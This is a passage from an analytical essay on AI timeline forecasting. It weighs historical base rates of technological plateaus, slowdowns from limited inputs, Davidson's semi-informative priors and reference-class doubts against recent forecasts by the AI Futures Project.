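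| Onset rate per year | Chance of a plateau first | Median arrival, 6-year plateaus | 90th percentile, 6-year plateaus | Median arrival, 20-year plateaus | 90th percentile, 20-year plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years | 17 years |
| 10% | 34% | 4 years | 17 years | 4 years | 48 years |
| 20% | 59% | 6 years | 27 years | 12 years | 81 years |

The average arrival time would be a misleading forecast here. With 20-year plateaus and an onset rate of 4%, the capability takes nearly nine years to arrive on average, but it has less than a 2% chance of arriving between seven and eleven years from now. If forecasters add a few years to every date to account for the risk of a plateau, they therefore pick a period in which the capability is unlikely to arrive.

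Some combinations in the table are more believable than others. With an onset rate of 20% and 20-year plateaus, a technology would spend nearly nine-tenths of its history on a plateau, whereas the series in the AI Impacts collection were flat about 45% of the time. Anyone who expects AI to stall often should therefore expect most of the plateaus to be short. The typical wait of 4.5 years for any commercial improvement doesn't belong in this calculation, because the present pace is an average that already includes such waits.

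The chance that a plateau starts before AI reaches a capability also depends on how many more years of progress the capability needs. If it needs one, the chance equals the annual onset rate. If it needs ten, the chance is 34% at an onset rate of 4% and 65% at 10%.

### How published forecasts allow for plateaus

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the most detailed AI forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI becomes an "automated coder", a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters run many simulations with different assumptions.

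The forecasters allow for surprises mostly by judgment, after running the simulations. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, because he expected the model to have unknown flaws and thought that training data might run short. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. That more than allows for 20-year plateaus with an onset rate of 4%, which under the method above would give a forecast with a median of mid-2032 a 90th percentile of about 2060. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, would not exist by 2050. That is close to the worked example, where the chance that the capability is still missing after 24 years is about 8%.

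The same group considers it reasonable to guess that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which implies a higher onset rate. One formula with this property is Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule with no past events, under which a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. METR's series starts with a model from 2019, so its trend is about seven years old. The formula gives it a 4/11, or 36%, chance of breaking within four years, which is close to the 10% row of the table. But a trend can also break by speeding up, as this one apparently did in 2024, so the rule overstates the risk of a plateau.

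In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's preferred measure for extrapolation to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The chance that a plateau begins within 21 months is 7% at an onset rate of 4% a year and 33% at 20% a year.

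Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the full model was overconfident. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If the simulated arrivals before 2030 were two years away on average, a chance of about 7% each year that a plateau starts would produce the first reduction. But Halstead had several reasons, and not all of them involve a plateau. They included the possibility that AI's reliability and judgment would improve more slowly than its technical skill.

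The latest forecasts leave much less time for a plateau to begin. In November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to all its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. With about a year to go, even a 10% annual chance of a plateau beginning would keep only one such forecast in ten from coming true.

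Lifland and his colleagues used several methods to estimate these dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement between these simple methods is only limited support for the dates, because each method extends a recent trend and would be wrong if that trend stopped.

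New evidence has moved these forecasts much further than any base rate could. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After the METR report, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then dropped from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the group now infers. Forecasters this surprised by an acceleration could be equally surprised by a slowdown. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates a lot.

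### When money, chips or data run short

Progress can also slow without stopping, most obviously because inputs are limited. AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth will slow in the near future as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Its extrapolation of revenue shows why the present growth can't last long. In late 2025 a leading AI company earned about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Unless AI takes over most economic activity by then, revenue growth will slow and companies will have less money to expand.

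A slowdown delays a forecast less than a plateau does. Suppose again that a capability needs four years of progress at the present pace, and that growth in computing power drives half of all progress. If that growth ends after two years, the remaining two years' worth of progress takes four, and the capability arrives after six years. The slowdown roughly doubles the time remaining when it begins, so it delays distant capabilities much more than nearby ones. It also widens the late end of a forecast's range. AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasts become more uncertain when a capability looks further away, partly because it expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years.

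In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought AI progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. He thought it might have sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. He expected progress to return to its long-run average rate once reinforcement learning took up most of their computing budget, since they could then no longer expand it as quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic over the next eleven months were evidence against a slowdown, though his two years are not yet over.

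Investment could also link the two questions in the worked example. Landymore reports that Bengio told The Guardian that many of the people putting trillions into AI expect steady advances at the current pace, and that a financial crash could therefore follow if progress stalled. If a plateau led investors to withdraw, companies would have fewer chips and researchers to help end it. The plateau might then last longer than one in a technology that needs little capital. Computer Go had its breakthrough after its main sponsor had left, but running random games on an ordinary computer cost little.

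### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Another way to use base rates is to ignore the current trend. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anybody has built AGI, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then estimates how likely this person should think it is that AGI will exist by the end of 2036.

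If each year is a trial, there had been 64 failures to develop AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, 1957, and nobody would have given AGI those odds then.

He therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the outset. The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The remaining inputs are the date when serious attempts began and the definition of a trial. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of no success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

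(X + n − 1) / (X + n − 1 + m).

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers an X between 100 and 1,000, based on past technologies that were ambitious goals of a serious scientific field and others that transformed work and society. With X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was (1 − 363/379), or 4%. The result depends heavily on the choice of X, which Davidson calls highly subjective, and much less on the other inputs to the calendar-year version.

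Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate. Davidson also defines a trial as a percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so many such trials would occur before 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
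| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions and gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other plausible assumptions gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

One reader of Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and called the framework useless. The article does describe the framework as a sequence of independent trials, which AI research obviously isn't. Davidson replies that the framework doesn't need the trials, because its formulas amount to a distribution over how much total effort AGI will take, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly.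 This answers the objection about trials, but the forecaster still needs a basis for the distribution, and few past technologies closely resemble AGI.

If we update the calendar-year version to the end of 2026 and assume that nobody has built AGI by Davidson's definition, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success by 2036 falls to 2.6%. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds to something similar being built before 2028. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI can do and meant his estimate as a starting point, so the two estimates are compatible. The difference between them shows that today's forecasts that AGI will arrive soon rest almost entirely on that evidence, and in particular on the assumption that recent trends will continue.

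In Davidson's framework, the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it is far away. A forecaster who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 would need to have believed in 1956 that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### If today's methods are not enough

Some researchers think that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however long companies keep improving them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that advanced AI needs an entirely new kind of "world model" trained on physical data as well as language, Landymore reports. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects slow progress for a more practical reason. Asked in October 2025 what was holding back coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had itself predicted that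 superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other *AI 2027* forecasters thought.

We can't tell from base rates whether LeCun is right. If he is, a plateau will come before the capability, which answers the first question and leaves only the second. With the four years of progress from the worked example, the median arrival would be 10 years away with six-year plateaus and 24 years away with 20-year plateaus. If a forecaster gives his view a 30% chance and ignores other plateaus, the median stays at four years, but the 90th percentile becomes about 14 years with short plateaus and 36 with long ones.

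The shorter plateau length probably fits LeCun's case better if the new method already exists in some form. In speech, vision and Go, researchers were already working on the winning approach when the old one stalled, so some of its development was done before the plateau began. If nobody has thought of the new method yet, the long waits for better algorithms are a more worrying precedent.

A missing method might not cause a visible plateau. Language models could keep improving on every existing test while making no progress on something the tests don't measure, such as learning from experience on the job. The forecaster's mistake would then be claiming that the capability was only four years of progress away, and adjusting for the rate at which plateaus begin would not correct it.

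Kokotajlo takes such gaps seriously but doubts that they will stop AI from speeding up its own development. In December 2025 he named two plausible limitations of current systems, their lack of continual learning and the amount of data they need. He argued that much larger versions of those systems might automate most AI research anyway, and that the automated researchers would soon find the missing methods. But automation won't get around the gaps if finding those methods requires the abilities that current systems lack.

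### Is AI in the right reference class?

The base rates come from tractors, bridges, lamps and disks, and there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to AI. One is that a tractor's fuel efficiency is a single metric, while AI has hundreds, and a plateau in one may not matter if another can take its place. Suppose that each metric has a 15% chance of stalling within four years, independently of the others. If any one of three skills is enough for a job, the chance that all three stall is about 0.3%. If the job needs all three, the chance that at least one stalls is 39%. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks suggests that real work often needs every skill, since an agent must be reliable at every step. Metrics that depend on the same chips and training methods will tend to stall together, which raises the first figure and lowers the second.

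AI's research effort has also grown much faster than that of most past technologies. A year of AI research may include as many attempts as decades of work on bridges, so AI's plateaus should be shorter. This is a sound reason to prefer the six-year column of the table to the 20-year one, but only while effort keeps growing. Naam argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that keeping up the pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources. If he is right, AI progress would slow when that growth ended, and rapid growth in effort could no longer be relied on to end the plateau quickly.

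A more fundamental objection is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI, whereas tractors never helped design their successors. According to thezvi, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more guarded, writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," as quoted by Mother Jones. Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is a reason to doubt an explosion but doesn't imply a plateau.

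Whether faster research lowers the risk of a plateau depends on what causes plateaus. If AI doubles the pace of research, four years' worth of progress takes two. If plateaus occur at random over time, as wars do, the chance of one during that progress drops from 15% to 8%. But if they come from obstacles at a certain level of progress, faster research reaches those obstacles sooner, and the chance stays at 15%. Most plateaus in computing hardware were of this second kind. Processors stalled when voltages could fall no further, and they would have stalled earlier if chip makers had moved faster. A plateau risk of 4% a year may therefore be too low for a technology that improves as quickly as AI, and the 10% row deserves more weight than the historical average alone would give it.

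How a plateau ends also depends on its cause. Several plateaus in the collection involved physical limits or a lack of demand, while a plateau in AI may be more likely to come from a missing idea. The record for algorithms, where progress also depends mainly on new ideas, suggests that this wouldn't make AI's plateaus shorter, even though an idea can arrive at any time. Even in their best decade, algorithms had a hazard rate only about as high as that of plateaus in other technologies. Experts can also mistake a missing idea for a physical limit, as many physicists did with superconductors.

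A deliberate slowdown is harder to fit into the reference class. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. On a chart, those ten years could look like a technological plateau, but progress would have stopped because people chose to stop it. The hazard rate would not help predict when progress would resume, because that would depend on an agreement between governments.

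Forecasters increasingly treat the possibility of a slowdown separately. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have stated their dates on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of when a capability will actually arrive must also include the chance of a slowdown. If that chance is 20%, the chance of a technical plateau is 15%, and the two are independent, the capability has a 68% chance of arriving on time. The two risks may well be connected, though, because governments have more reason to intervene when AI is improving quickly than when it has stalled.

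For the same reason, anyone who later adds AI to a collection of plateaus should not count a deliberate slowdown as an ordinary plateau. Doing so would raise the estimated onset rate even though the technology had been improving unusually fast when people stopped it. Telling the two apart may require data that companies seldom publish, such as how quickly their unreleased models were improving before the slowdown. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published some data of this kind in November 2026. The data showed how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time during pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI also proposed that companies use this metric to pace their progress. If they agreed on a pace, a flat line would show that they were keeping to the agreement, and nobody could tell from it whether the technology could still improve.
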